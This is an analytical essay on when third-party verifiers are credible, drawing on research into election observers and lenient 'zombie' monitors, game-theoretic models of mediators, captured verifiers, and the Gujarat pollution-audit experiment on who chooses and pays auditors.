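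Coverage was uneven. Observers reached 70% of stations in Yerevan, the capital, but only about a quarter in some regions, so the gap might reflect President Kocharian being less popular in the capital. When Hyde controlled for whether a station was urban and whether it was near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed territory Kocharian came from, the first-round gap fell only to 5.5 points. She also found that second-round visits were unrelated to turnout or the leading candidates' results in the first round, as one would expect if the choice of stations was close to random. She could not check the first-round assignment directly because she had no earlier results or opinion polls for individual stations.

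Kocharian officially won 49.48% in the first round, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff. Observers visited about 42% of stations, so a loss of 5.9 points at each would have lowered his national share by roughly 2.5 points. Hyde suggests that the observers' presence may have forced the second round, which Kocharian won.

This inference holds only if the fraud that observers prevented did not move to other stations. Suppose a party plans to stuff 60 ballots at each of two stations, sees observers at one, and stuffs 120 at the other. The comparison would show a gap of 120 votes, though the total fraud had not changed. The OSCE did not announce its routes, which made such a switch harder but not impossible during a long polling day. The comparison also cannot detect anything that affects all stations equally, such as biased television coverage or a faulty voter register. Nor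 can it show how much fraud there would have been without the invitation, because every station was in a country that had invited observers.

Hyde ran a second experiment in Indonesia in 2004, with observers from the Carter Center, founded by former US president Jimmy Carter. This time she randomly assigned villages and neighbourhoods to teams, within districts that the Center had picked for access and safety. Few people expected widespread fraud on polling day. Observers increased the vote for the incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, who lost anyway and handed over power peacefully. Hyde attributes the increase to officials following the rules more closely when observers were there.

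The two cases suggest that observers are a burden only to governments that cheat, which is what a costly signal requires. But two elections are a small sample, and the Indonesian case shows that not every change in votes at a visited station should be treated as prevented fraud. The Armenian result also helps explain why a cheating government might accept observers, since Kocharian lost some votes because of them but still kept his office.

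### How often monitors clear a bad election

The risk in inviting observers depends on whether they will report what they find. In *Monitoring Democracy* (2012), Kelley asks how reliable observers' assessments are when their organisations share no uniform standards. Her summary of the research, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2012), draws on 1,324 national elections between 1975 and 2004, about a third of them monitored, and on more than 40,000 pages of monitors' documents.

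Monitors found moderate or serious problems in more than half of the elections they monitored and judged over a fifth unacceptable, counting the harshest verdict where several organisations were present. But they often disagreed with each other. After Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, the Commonwealth and a South African institute were highly critical, while a group of West African states praised the vote.

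Kelley rated each organisation by how often it criticised elections that other monitors or the US State Department considered highly problematic. She counted it as high-quality if it did so at least half the time. Only eight of the 21 organisations she lists met this standard, among them the OSCE, the OAS and the Carter Center. The standard is low, because an organisation can meet it while failing to criticise half of all highly problematic elections. Even if such an organisation never wrongly criticised an election, its approval would raise an audience's confidence that an election was not highly problematic from 50% to only 67%.

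She found many cases in which monitors were too lenient and no evidence that any had invented fraud, so she assumes the most critical assessment is usually the most credible. In the terms used here, p is often low and f is close to zero. An adverse report from election observers therefore deserves much more weight than a clean one.

Monitors have several reasons to be lenient. *D-Minus Elections* (2009), an earlier article by Kelley, calls their endorsements of highly flawed elections puzzling because their influence rests largely on their credibility. Much of her later explanation concerns the governments behind the monitors. Member states put pressure on the organisations they make up, and the regional organisations with more undemocratic members are the least neutral. Monitors may fear that criticism will damage relations between states or set off violence. An organisation that has put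 a lot of money and staff into an election may also want to call it a success, as Kelley thinks happened when the OSCE both supervised and judged Bosnia's 1996 election.

Leniency can also come from good intentions. Among the biases Kelley identifies, as summarised by the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, observers react more strongly to open fraud around polling day than to administrative or pre-election problems, and because they want democracy to succeed, they may go easy on a country that is improving but still falls short. Dodsworth's *Double standards* finds that between 1991 and 2012 Western observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than in elections of the same quality elsewhere. Their wish to reward progress explains part of the difference before 2002 but much less of it afterwards. The Monkey Cage's *Do international observers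 go easy on African elections* (2018) recounts that observers cautiously endorsed Kenya's 2017 presidential election, which the Supreme Court then annulled because the process had not been transparent or verifiable enough.

Kelley also compared elections by who monitored them, leaving out one-party states, countries already rated free, and special cases such as elections after a coup.

| Observers present | Elections of acceptable quality | Elections in which power changed hands |
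| --- | --- | --- |
| High-quality | 61% | 35% |
| Low-quality only | 49% | 15% |
| None | 48% | 12% |

She takes this as evidence that better organisations are more effective. That may be partly true, but governments that intend to hold honest elections also have less reason to avoid a strict monitor. Fortna met the same selection problem with peacekeepers. Under either explanation, a strict monitor is a good sign, and a weak one is hardly a better sign than no monitor at all. The last row also shows that unmonitored elections in this period were about as likely to be acceptable as those with weak monitors, which casts some doubt on treating refusal as a sign of guilt. However, much of the data comes from before invitations became routine.

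### The spread of lenient monitors

A government that has to invite monitors can look for ones that will not embarrass it. Low-quality monitors, also called "zombie" monitors, are international groups that are neither willing nor able to report fraud. They attended around 23% of national elections outside the long-established democracies in 2000 and 39% in 2020, while the number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly stable. These counts rely on rough proxies for quality, such as whether a group has signed a 2005 declaration of principles for election observers or usually publishes its final reports. Of the 141 groups active in those years, 107 had not signed the declaration.

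Some election-monitoring groups send a handful of people for polling day alone and visit few stations or none. They may look much like other missions to voters, since they have official-sounding names and often bring a former politician or two. A government can usually find out in advance how lenient a group is, but the public usually can't. A dishonest government can therefore invite a lenient group and get credit for risking exposure, even though it faces little risk.

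Governments often invite both critical and compliant monitors. Ten organisations monitored Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of February 2020. The OSCE concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a grouping of former Soviet republics, found the election competitive, open and free in a 10-page report. *Blaming the Refs* describes two ways governments respond to criticism from observers. They attack the critics' competence or legitimacy, or they use compliant monitors to supply a competing endorsement. The second method can work by leaving people unsure which monitors to trust, even if it convinces no one that the election was clean. Protests after flawed elections are less likely when monitors disagree than when they all condemn the vote.

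But a government may invite a lenient monitor without intending to cheat. South Africa, a democracy, has hosted low-quality monitors from its own regional organisation, and so has Botswana. Governments issue some of these invitations for diplomatic reasons. Russia has been the main sponsor of lenient observation since the early 2000s, after the OSCE repeatedly criticised elections in the post-Soviet region. With other factors held at their averages, a country that sells nothing to Russia has a 42% chance of hosting a low-quality group, compared with 60% for one that sends a quarter of its exports there. A country's level of democracy predicts such invitations less consistently than its ties with Russia do. A better sign of a government's intentions is therefore whether it also let in a monitor that might have criticised it.

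### Which observers do citizens believe?

Citizens do not always rate observers the way specialists do. In a survey experiment in Tunisia, the political scientists Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather found that Arab League observers increased people's trust in an election more than higher-quality observers from the European Union or the United States did. Many of the Arab League's member states are authoritarian, and specialists do not rate its missions highly, but Tunisians saw its observers as relatively capable and unbiased. Being local is not enough to earn that trust, since research in Tunisia and Zambia suggests that citizens consider domestic observers less capable and less neutral than some international groups.

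Observers' nationality matters here because most citizens have no record of past verdicts, so they have to estimate p and f from what they can easily see, such as where a group comes from. Judging observers by nationality may be reasonable where people have grounds to suspect Western governments of serving their own interests. But a dishonest government can exploit it, because the group its voters trust most may rarely criticise anyone.

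The same invitation can therefore have opposite effects on two audiences. An OSCE or EU mission may impress foreign donors more than voters, and an Arab League mission may do the reverse. A government may innocently invite more than one group to convince both audiences, so a mixture of strict and lenient monitors is harder to interpret.

### The choice of monitor and its terms

When nearly every government invites monitors, an invitation is weak evidence of sincerity, and the choice of monitor is better evidence. For example, 100 governments, half of them sincere, might all invite observers. If 40 of the sincere governments and 15 of the insincere ones admit a strict monitor, and the rest admit only a lenient one, the chance of sincerity is 73% for governments with a strict monitor and 22% for the others. An audience that cannot tell strict monitors from lenient ones should put the chance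 at 50% for every government, however many observers arrive.

Even when the monitor is reputable, the terms a government sets can reveal that it intends to cheat. According to the ACE Project, before Zimbabwe's 2000 election Mugabe's government tried to select groups it expected to be favourable, refused accreditation to others, limited the size of missions and kept observers away from critical preparations. Some groups adapted their delegations to the restrictions, while others denounced them. Yuen's finding that peace fails more often under restricted peacekeeping missions also suggests that restrictions can be a sign of bad intent.

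Monitors can also decline an invitation. The OAS declined to observe a Venezuelan election in 2004 because the invitation came only two weeks ahead, and the OSCE stayed away from Russia in 2008 because the authorities put obstacles in its way. Before Mexico's 2000 election, the Carter Center requested and received a very high level of access to the electoral administration. Kelley recommends that monitors set such conditions more often, partly because a government that won't cooperate over observation is unlikely to take advice either. If a monitor is known to refuse bad terms, the audience can infer from its presence that the terms were acceptable. But Kelley also notes that friendlier observers are likely to replace a strict monitor that stays away.

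### Deterrence without a signal

Inviting observers may change a government's behaviour even when the invitation reveals nothing about its intentions. If officials stuff fewer ballots while observers are in the room, voters benefit even if the president invited them only for show. The Armenian result is the main evidence for this. *The Effect of Election Observation*, which uses polling-station results from Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, also finds that OSCE observers had both an immediate and a lasting effect on the behaviour of domestic political actors. An audience that cares only about conduct may therefore have reason to press reluctant governments to accept observers, even though the pressure makes their invitations a poor signal of their intentions.

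How well monitors deter cheating depends on the country. Kelley concludes that monitors can improve elections but usually don't. They help most where citizens already demand reform or foreign governments are willing to use their influence, and least where leaders have no intention of giving up power, though those are the governments that most need deterring.

Parties that invite monitors can also cheat in ways that observers are less likely to notice or condemn. The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* describes how, after the OSCE's damning report on voting in Armenia in 2003, Kocharian and his allies encouraged biased media coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for them. Pro-government parties won the 2007 parliamentary elections, and the monitors gave Armenia a passing grade. The research it describes covered 944 elections from 1990 to 2007 and found that declines in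 the rule of law tended to follow high-quality monitoring. The researchers see Armenia as typical, with governments giving up crude fraud for methods that do more lasting damage to institutions. This association can't prove that monitoring caused the decline, because strict monitors may go where institutions are already weakening. But it is a reason to ask whether a verifier watches the stage at which a host would now choose to cheat, which may no longer be the ballot count on polling day.

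## Why an impartial verifier may not be believed

Many of the lenient election monitors answered to governments that wanted the elections declared clean. A verifier with no stake in which side gains is the natural remedy, but it may still care a great deal about getting an agreement, which would give it a reason to tell each side whatever will produce one. Political scientists have analyzed this problem for mediators, who pass information between the parties to a dispute.

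### A mediator that only wants peace

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) models a mediator who urges one side to make a concession, saying that the other side will otherwise fight. The side that hears from the mediator, the listener, holds 60% of a territory, and the opponent holds 40%. If they fight, the listener has a 40% chance of winning, and the war harms it as much as losing 30% of the territory would, so it would much rather keep what it has. The opponent might prefer to fight, depending on how bad it finds war, which only the opponent knows. Half of all possible opponents would fight rather than accept their present share.

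The mediator has a hint about which kind of opponent the listener faces, and the hint is right 60% of the time. The mediator sends the listener a message, the listener makes one offer, and the opponent accepts it or goes to war.

By Kydd's formulas, with the values used for his diagrams, a listener who believes a message that the opponent will probably back down offers the opponent 50% of the territory. A listener who believes that the opponent will probably fight offers 58%. Fewer opponents reject the larger offer, so the message affects the chance of war.

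| What the mediator has learned | Chance of war if it says the opponent will back down | Chance of war if it says the opponent will fight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The opponent will probably back down | 20% | 3% |
| The opponent will probably fight | 30% | 5% |

Saying that the opponent will fight makes war less likely in both rows. A mediator that only wants to avoid war will therefore say so whatever it has learned. The listener can work this out, so it ignores the warning, even a true one, and makes the offer it would have made anyway. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because the sender loses nothing by sending them. They matter only if the listener has some reason to believe them.

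If the mediator also wants the listener to keep its territory, it has a reason to avoid false warnings, which would make the listener give away land it could have kept. In the example, a mediator that minds war as much as the listener does will tell the truth in both cases if it values the listener's territory between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as the listener does. If it values the territory less than that, it exaggerates the danger to prevent a war, and if it values the territory more, it plays down the danger to save territory. A mediator that favours the opponent has even more reason to exaggerate.

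Kydd illustrates this with two cases. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with the British and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia sided with Serbia and had no obvious reason to invent the danger, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms.

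The cases illustrate the argument but do not test it. Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia's preferences had moved away from Milošević's and the invasion threat mattered little. He finds broader support in Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which states that had challenged the status quo did worse when the mediator was their ally. That fits the idea that mediators win concessions from the side they favour, but many of those mediators were great powers, which could have used threats and rewards instead of information.

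Good mediators of this kind are also hard to find, because they have to favour the listener but know something new about the opponent. People usually learn about a party by spending time with it, which may lead them to adopt its point of view. Haig's long association with British officials let him judge British intentions, but it also made him useless to the Argentines. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a similar trade-off for a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. Sometimes the leader does best to drop the aligned adviser, because this keeps the better-informed adviser truthful.

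### Vouching for someone's intentions

A verifier's job is closer to vouching for someone's honesty than to telling a listener how far an opponent will go. Kydd turned to vouching in *The Honest Broker* (2005), a working paper whose final version is *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006).

Suppose two parties can each cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it exploits the other. A party is trustworthy if it would get no more than 1 by exploiting the other, but even a trustworthy party will cheat if it is too afraid of being exploited. For example, if it would get 0.5 by exploiting the other and lose 1 by being exploited, it should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. The mediator has some evidence about each party's character and tells each what to expect of the other.

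Kydd finds that in a single interaction a mediator is credible only if it would rather see no cooperation than see either side exploit the other. He calls such a mediator *exploitation averse*. A mediator that cares only about cooperation will vouch for both parties regardless of its evidence, because vouching can only make cooperation more likely.

The result comes down to one condition when a verifier is reporting on a single host. Let G be what the verifier gains if the audience relies on the promise and the host keeps it. Let L be what the verifier loses if the audience relies on the promise and the host breaks it, and q the probability that the host is complying, given what the verifier has found. If the audience relies on the host only when the verifier vouches for it, vouching is worth qG − (1 − q)L to the verifier and a warning is worth nothing. A verifier that has found signs of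 a breach will therefore report them only if

(1 − q)L > qG.

The usual verifier has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If q starts at 50%, it falls to about 6% after the verifier finds a breach, and the verifier will report the breach if L is more than one-sixteenth of G. If the verifier finds nothing, q rises to 83%, and the verifier will clear the host if L is less than 4.75 times G. Its report follows its findings when L is between those limits. For a verifier that detects only 30% of breaches, the limits narrow to about one-sixth of G and 1.4 times G. Less conclusive evidence therefore requires the verifier's interests to match the audience's more closely.

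A verifier fails the condition if it wants an agreement regardless of whether the host will comply. If it neither gains nor loses from a broken promise, L is zero, and even a 6% chance that the host will comply makes vouching worthwhile. The problem is worse for an organisation whose budget or prestige depends on getting an agreement signed. It gains G even if the host cheats, so L is effectively −G, and vouching is worth G whatever it found. The audience should learn nothing from such a verifier's clean report, even if the verifier is neutral between the two sides.

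### Why the two models disagree

In Kydd's 2003 model, a mediator has to be biased to be believed, while in his 2006 model, bias makes it useless in a single interaction. One reason is that the mediator in the earlier model has to convince only the listener, so it only has to be on the listener's side, while the mediator in the later model has to reassure both parties. A mediator biased towards the first party can honestly warn that party about the second, but it would also let the first exploit the second, so the second has no reason to believe the mediator.

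The mediator's preferences also differ between the models. In the 2003 model, it either wants one side to get more or does not care how the parties divide the territory. Kydd later added a mediator that prefers a compromise to total victory for either side. Cheating makes a lopsided outcome more likely, so this mediator does not want either party to cheat. Kydd describes it as biased towards both sides in a sense, since it shares each side's wish not to be exploited. To be believed, it must also not be too averse to conflict, or it will say anything to prevent one.

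People often use the word "impartial" without making this distinction. When George Mitchell mediated in Northern Ireland in the 1990s, he assured the parties that he was impartial and only wanted to help. Kydd points out that this could mean Mitchell had no preference about the outcome and only wanted the conflict resolved, in which case the model implies that the parties had no reason to believe his reassurances. Mediators inspire more trust if they say what kind of deal they would refuse to recommend.

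In both models, a mediator who cares only about avoiding conflict will fail. The difference between the models matters less for one-sided verification, because when only the host has made a promise, the verifier has to reassure only the audience, and it does not matter whether the host would believe it. A verifier that leans towards the audience is then credible in both models, provided it is still willing to clear a host that has kept its promise.

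Kydd assumes that mediators have no intrinsic commitment to honesty. Some verifiers surely do, and would report a breach even if that ruined an agreement they badly wanted. But an audience that did not choose the verifier usually knows more about its incentives than its character, so it has reason to judge the verifier first by its incentives.

### Findings that go against a verifier's bias

Calvert's *The value of biased information* (1985) gives a different reason to listen to biased sources. Its advisers are imperfect judges who lean towards one answer, as lenient or strict examiners do, and they do not decide whether to lie. When such an adviser recommends something against its known bias, the surprise gives a decision maker a warning that a neutral adviser could not (Myers 1998, *When biased advice is a good thing*).

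Suppose a customer thinks a host is 90% likely to keep its promise, and will rely on the host as long as compliance is more likely than not. A neutral verifier is right 80% of the time about both compliant and non-compliant hosts. If it reports a breach, the customer's estimate falls to 69%, so the customer still relies on the host. Since no report from this verifier could change the decision, the customer has no use for it.

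A lenient verifier clears 98% of compliant hosts but catches 40% of those that will break their promise. If this verifier reports a breach, the customer's belief that the host will comply falls to 31%, and the customer walks away. Among 1,000 such hosts, the customer would avoid 40 that would have broken their promise and wrongly reject 18 that would have kept it. Although the lenient verifier catches half as many breaches as the neutral one, it is the only one worth consulting.

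The advice reverses for a doubtful audience. Suppose a rival thinks the host is only 10% likely to comply. A clean report from the neutral verifier raises that to 31%. A clean report from a severe critic that clears 40% of compliant hosts and 2% of non-compliant ones would raise it to 69%. The people hardest to convince therefore learn most from a verifier that is inclined to find fault but still clears some hosts, which is usually the kind hosts are least willing to pick.

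Kydd notes that his argument has a different basis from Calvert's. In Calvert's model, biased advice is useful because a surprising recommendation is strong evidence. In Kydd's model, the listener prefers a biased mediator because only a biased one has a reason to be honest.

### A verifier that may be captured

The same reasoning applies when an audience suspects a verifier of something worse than leniency. A *captured verifier* gives a clean report whatever it finds, perhaps because the host pays it. Suppose the audience thinks there is a 30% chance the verifier is captured. If it isn't, p is 0.8 and f is 0.05. Both kinds of host let the verifier in, so the audience still starts at 50%.

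In a hypothetical group of 1,000 compliant hosts and 1,000 that have broken their promise, captured verifiers clear 300 of each. Honest verifiers clear 665 of the compliant hosts and wrongly clear 140 of the others. Of the 1,405 clean reports, 965 are correct, so a clean report raises the audience's belief that a host is compliant from 50% to only 69%, compared with 83% for a verifier known to be honest. If the audience puts the chance of capture at 50% instead of 30%, its belief rises to 62%, and at 90% to 52%.

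The possibility of capture does not weaken adverse reports as evidence, because captured verifiers never issue them. Honest verifiers report 560 of the breaches and wrongly accuse 35 compliant hosts, so the ratio is still 16 to 1, and belief in compliance still falls to 6%. If c is the chance of capture, the detection rate p and the false-alarm rate f are both multiplied by 1 − c, which cancels out of the ratio p/f.

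Each report also changes what the audience should think of the verifier. A clean report raises the chance that the verifier is captured from 30% to 43%. Five clean reports in a row, on different hosts that were each 50% likely to comply, raise it to 87%. One adverse report reduces it to zero, so the audience should then give the verifier's next clean report full weight.

An adverse finding is evidence of a verifier's independence only if it hurts the host. To look independent, a captured verifier could publish criticism that the host does not mind. If it did so in one report out of five regardless of what it found, an adverse report would have a ratio of only 6.5 to 1, and there would still be a 17% chance that the verifier was captured. The audience therefore has to consider what the host lost by the finding. For instance, METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning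 threshold is better evidence of independence if Anthropic would have preferred that it not be published. A finding that a company's product is alarmingly powerful could even help the company with investors.

The audience may also suspect that the verifier is biased against hosts. If it sees a 30% chance that the verifier condemns every host, an adverse report lowers its belief in compliance only to 28%, while a clean report keeps its full force. A host that claims its inspector is a rival's agent is making this argument. If the host is right, the audience should be even more impressed when that inspector clears it.

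### What makes lying costly

A verifier with the wrong preferences may still tell the truth if it expects lying to hurt it later. In an extension of his second model, Kydd supposes that parties keep hiring a mediator until it vouches for someone who then cheats, after which nobody hires it again. A mediator that is indifferent to exploitation, or somewhat biased, can then be honest to protect its future work. If it is too biased, it gains more from lying now than it could from any future work.

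How well this works depends on how often broken promises come to light. The verifier in the earlier example gains 10 from getting an agreement signed, whether or not the host keeps its promise. It has found a breach, so the host is 94% likely to be cheating. If every broken promise came to light, the prospect of losing future work worth 10.6 would be enough to keep the verifier honest. If only one in five did, the future work would have to be worth about 53.

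The mediator must also care about the future. Kydd observes that when President Clinton mediated between Yasser Arafat and Ehud Barak at Camp David in 2000, success would have brought him an enormous reward and he had little reason to worry about future mediation. The judges who settled disputes between merchants at medieval fairs had the opposite incentives. They kept records of which traders had behaved badly, traders consulted them before making deals, and no single deal was worth risking the judges' reputation. Permanent international organisations, or countries that specialise in mediation, may have incentives closer to those of the judges.

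Reputation deters false clean reports more than false warnings. A false clean report can be exposed when the host cheats, but a false warning that succeeds leaves no such evidence. If a mediator falsely says that an opponent will fight and the listener gives way, nobody finds out that the opponent would have backed down. In Kydd's repeated model, a mediator that warns each party against the other is sure to keep its job. It refrains from warning against everyone only because it would miss the rewards from successful cooperation.

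In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* (2011), Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add a penalty for deception to Kydd's earlier model. They argue that if the penalty is large enough, a mediator can be credible without favouring the listener. In the numerical example above, an unbiased mediator that learns the opponent will probably back down can reduce the chance of war from 20% to 3% by lying. War does the mediator harm equal to 30% of the territory's value, so the lie is worth about 5% of that value to it, and any larger expected penalty would keep it honest.

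Crescenzi and colleagues call their theory supply-side because the costs a mediator would face for lying determine how many credible mediators are available. They expect these costs to be higher for democracies, and for states that belong to the same international organisations as the disputants. For one-sided verification, this suggests looking at who could punish the verifier for lying. If only the host can punish the verifier, it will punish honest adverse reports. If the sceptical audience or the verifier's other clients can punish lying, the audience has more reason to believe an unbiased verifier.

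### What a costly act reveals about a verifier

An audience can sometimes judge a verifier's motives from what the verifier is willing to give up. In a related case, people often give up something to punish selfish behaviour that did not harm them. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* that punishing can show that the punisher is trustworthy, because it is a smaller net burden for people who already gain by being trustworthy. For example, an employee whose boss rewards reliability may also earn the boss's approval by confronting a colleague who shirks.

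Suppose a person loses 5 points by punishing someone and gains 4 by being trusted afterwards. Someone who benefits from being trustworthy also gains 3 points for deterring bad behaviour, so they end up 2 points ahead if they punish. Someone without that reward would end up 1 point behind, so they don't punish. Observers are then right to trust people who punish. In experiments with economic games, Jordan and colleagues found that participants trusted punishers more than non-punishers, and that punishers did behave in a more trustworthy way. Punishment was a weaker signal when people could also help others directly, since helping was better evidence of their character.

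As with hosts, an act is evidence of a third party's good motives only if it would be harder for a third party with bad motives. If a verifier publishes a damaging report and loses access to the host, that is evidence that it has not been captured, because a captured verifier depends on the host's favour and would find the loss much harder to bear. A verifier that spends a lot of its own money on an inspection shows only that it wanted to be there, which a rival's agent might want just as much. Likewise, a state that intervenes in a quarrel at great expense may be defending a rule or pursuing its own interest, so the expense is evidence of good motives only if the state would not have paid it for selfish reasons.

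### When the verifier knows only what it is told

So far the mediator has had some evidence of its own. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) consider a mediator that knows only what the parties tell it, in disputes where the parties are unsure of each other's resolve or costs of fighting. An opponent that dreads war can get a better offer by pretending that it doesn't, so it has reason to deceive any mediator whose word will influence the other side. It can safely tell the truth if the mediator's word will have no influence, but then the truth does no good. Fey and Ramsay show that this problem arises for every such mediator, whatever its bias and however it conducts the talks.

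A mediator needs an independent source of information. Fey and Ramsay's example is Robert Gates's mission to India and Pakistan in 1990, when he showed both governments American intelligence and war-gaming results about the consequences of a war. They also reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only passed on information, without an outside source, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. The same data had earlier seemed to show that mediation promotes peaceful settlement.

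A verifier has reason to discount findings based on interviews and documents that the host selected. If the host controls all the evidence, even a verifier with ideal motives can offer no more assurance than the host's own word.

### A laboratory test

The result changes when the private information is about strength. A party's strength, unlike its dislike of fighting, affects what its opponent would get from a war. Theorists have shown that in some of these disputes a mediator with no information of its own can still make peace more likely. It hears each party in confidence and recommends a deal that leaves each unsure of the other's strength. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this in 12 sessions with 12 participants each, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College.

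Pairs of participants had to divide 100 points. The computer secretly made each of them strong or weak. If they failed to agree, only 70 points remained. A strong player facing a weak one got all 70, and equally matched players got 35 each. In one version, players told each other whether they were strong or weak, truthfully or not, before making their demands. In another, they told a computer, which recommended a division or refused to mediate, following a published rule designed to produce as much agreement as possible. Each participant played 20 rounds of both versions.

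| Chance that a player is strong | Weak players who admitted it: direct talks | Weak players who admitted it: computer mediator | Peace: direct talks | Peace: computer mediator | Peace with the mediator in theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-half | 31% | 57% | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
| One-third | 30% | 64% | 49% | 46% | 78% |

Players were much more honest with the mediator, but they did not make peace more often. When other participants mediated without a fixed rule, peace was even less common, at 50% and 40%.

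The rule explains some of the failure. When each player had an even chance of being strong, the computer sometimes recommended an equal split to two strong players, and sometimes to a strong and a weak one. A strong player offered 50 could not tell which kind of opponent it faced. If everyone was honest, the opponent was strong with probability 4/7. Rejecting the offer would then bring 35 against a strong opponent and 70 against a weak one, an average of exactly 50, so the player had no reason to reject. But if one weak player in ten lied, rejecting would average about 50.3. Strong players who had told the truth turned down more than a third of these offers. Each player lost little by such choices, but a single refusal was enough to start a conflict.

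False claims of strength also led the computer to refuse more often. It had to refuse sometimes, because otherwise weak players would have had nothing to lose by claiming to be strong. Kydd had objected to theories of this kind, arguing that a real mediator who wants to prevent conflict will not walk away from a deal it could get. Casella and colleagues reply that professional mediators with long-term reputations may be able to commit to walking away. In the experiment, the computer's commitment was beyond doubt, but the computer still did not bring more peace.

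Nobody could reasonably have suspected the computer of favouring a player or bending its rule, but a strong player could not rule out that some opponents had lied to it. An inspector with its own evidence would reduce that doubt, but the experiment did not include one. The participants were also strangers playing for an average of $28 in about 90 minutes, so we can learn little from the failure rate about negotiations between states or companies. Still, hosts may speak more frankly to a confidential verifier without the audience becoming more willing to act on its advice.

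## Who chooses and pays the verifier

A verifier that hopes the host will hire it again has a reason to be lenient. Pollution audits in western India provide the best evidence of how much this matters and whether choosing and paying verifiers differently would help.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to both the plant and the state regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, in which the plant no longer chose or paid its auditor.

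The ordinary system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

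The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
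- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors at these plants had reported 93% of readings within the legal limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 41% within the limit and 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

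These figures imply rough detection rates. Under the old rules, the colleges found that about 44% of readings were above the limit, while auditors reported only about 16%. If the auditors raised no false alarms, p was about 0.35. The same calculation for plants under the new rules gives about 0.86. When an auditor reported a reading as compliant, the report was correct about 66% of the time under the old rules and 92% under the new ones.

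Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. This supports judging a verifier by its incentives when its character is unknown.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave those plants the most reason to clean up. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the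 old rules. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, although other samples from the same plants suggest that the extreme readings were genuine.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks each contributed to the improvement. The researchers introduced them together because the sample was too small to test each one separately.

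Incentive pay started a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations under the new rules, with no such jump under the old rules. That suggests rewarding accuracy had an effect, but nobody randomised the timing, and something else may have changed for those plants at the same time. The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, but not at plants under the new ones, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might check old-rules plants too.

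Duflo and colleagues argue that each part works only in combination with the others. Suppose an honest adverse report costs an auditor 100 in lost business, and being caught in a false clean report costs it 300. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected penalty for a false report is 15, so the auditor lies. Back-checks that raise the chance to 20% increase the expected penalty to 60, which is still less than 100. Random assignment without back-checks removes the threat of lost business, but it also fails if the plant can still offer a bribe of 20, which is more than 15. With both changes, the expected penalty of 60 exceeds the bribe of 20, so the auditor tells the truth.

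For the same reason, central payment alone would achieve little. An auditor paid from a pool still wants clients to pick it, so it still benefits from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment could also fail if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

Several features of Gujarat made the reform easier than it would be elsewhere. A second team can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment, so it is easy to reward auditors for accuracy. The regulator could act on bad results, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. The law also required the audits. Plants under the new rules were about as likely to submit one as other plants, but a host that is free to refuse might not accept an auditor it had not picked. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether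 an industry would keep paying into one.

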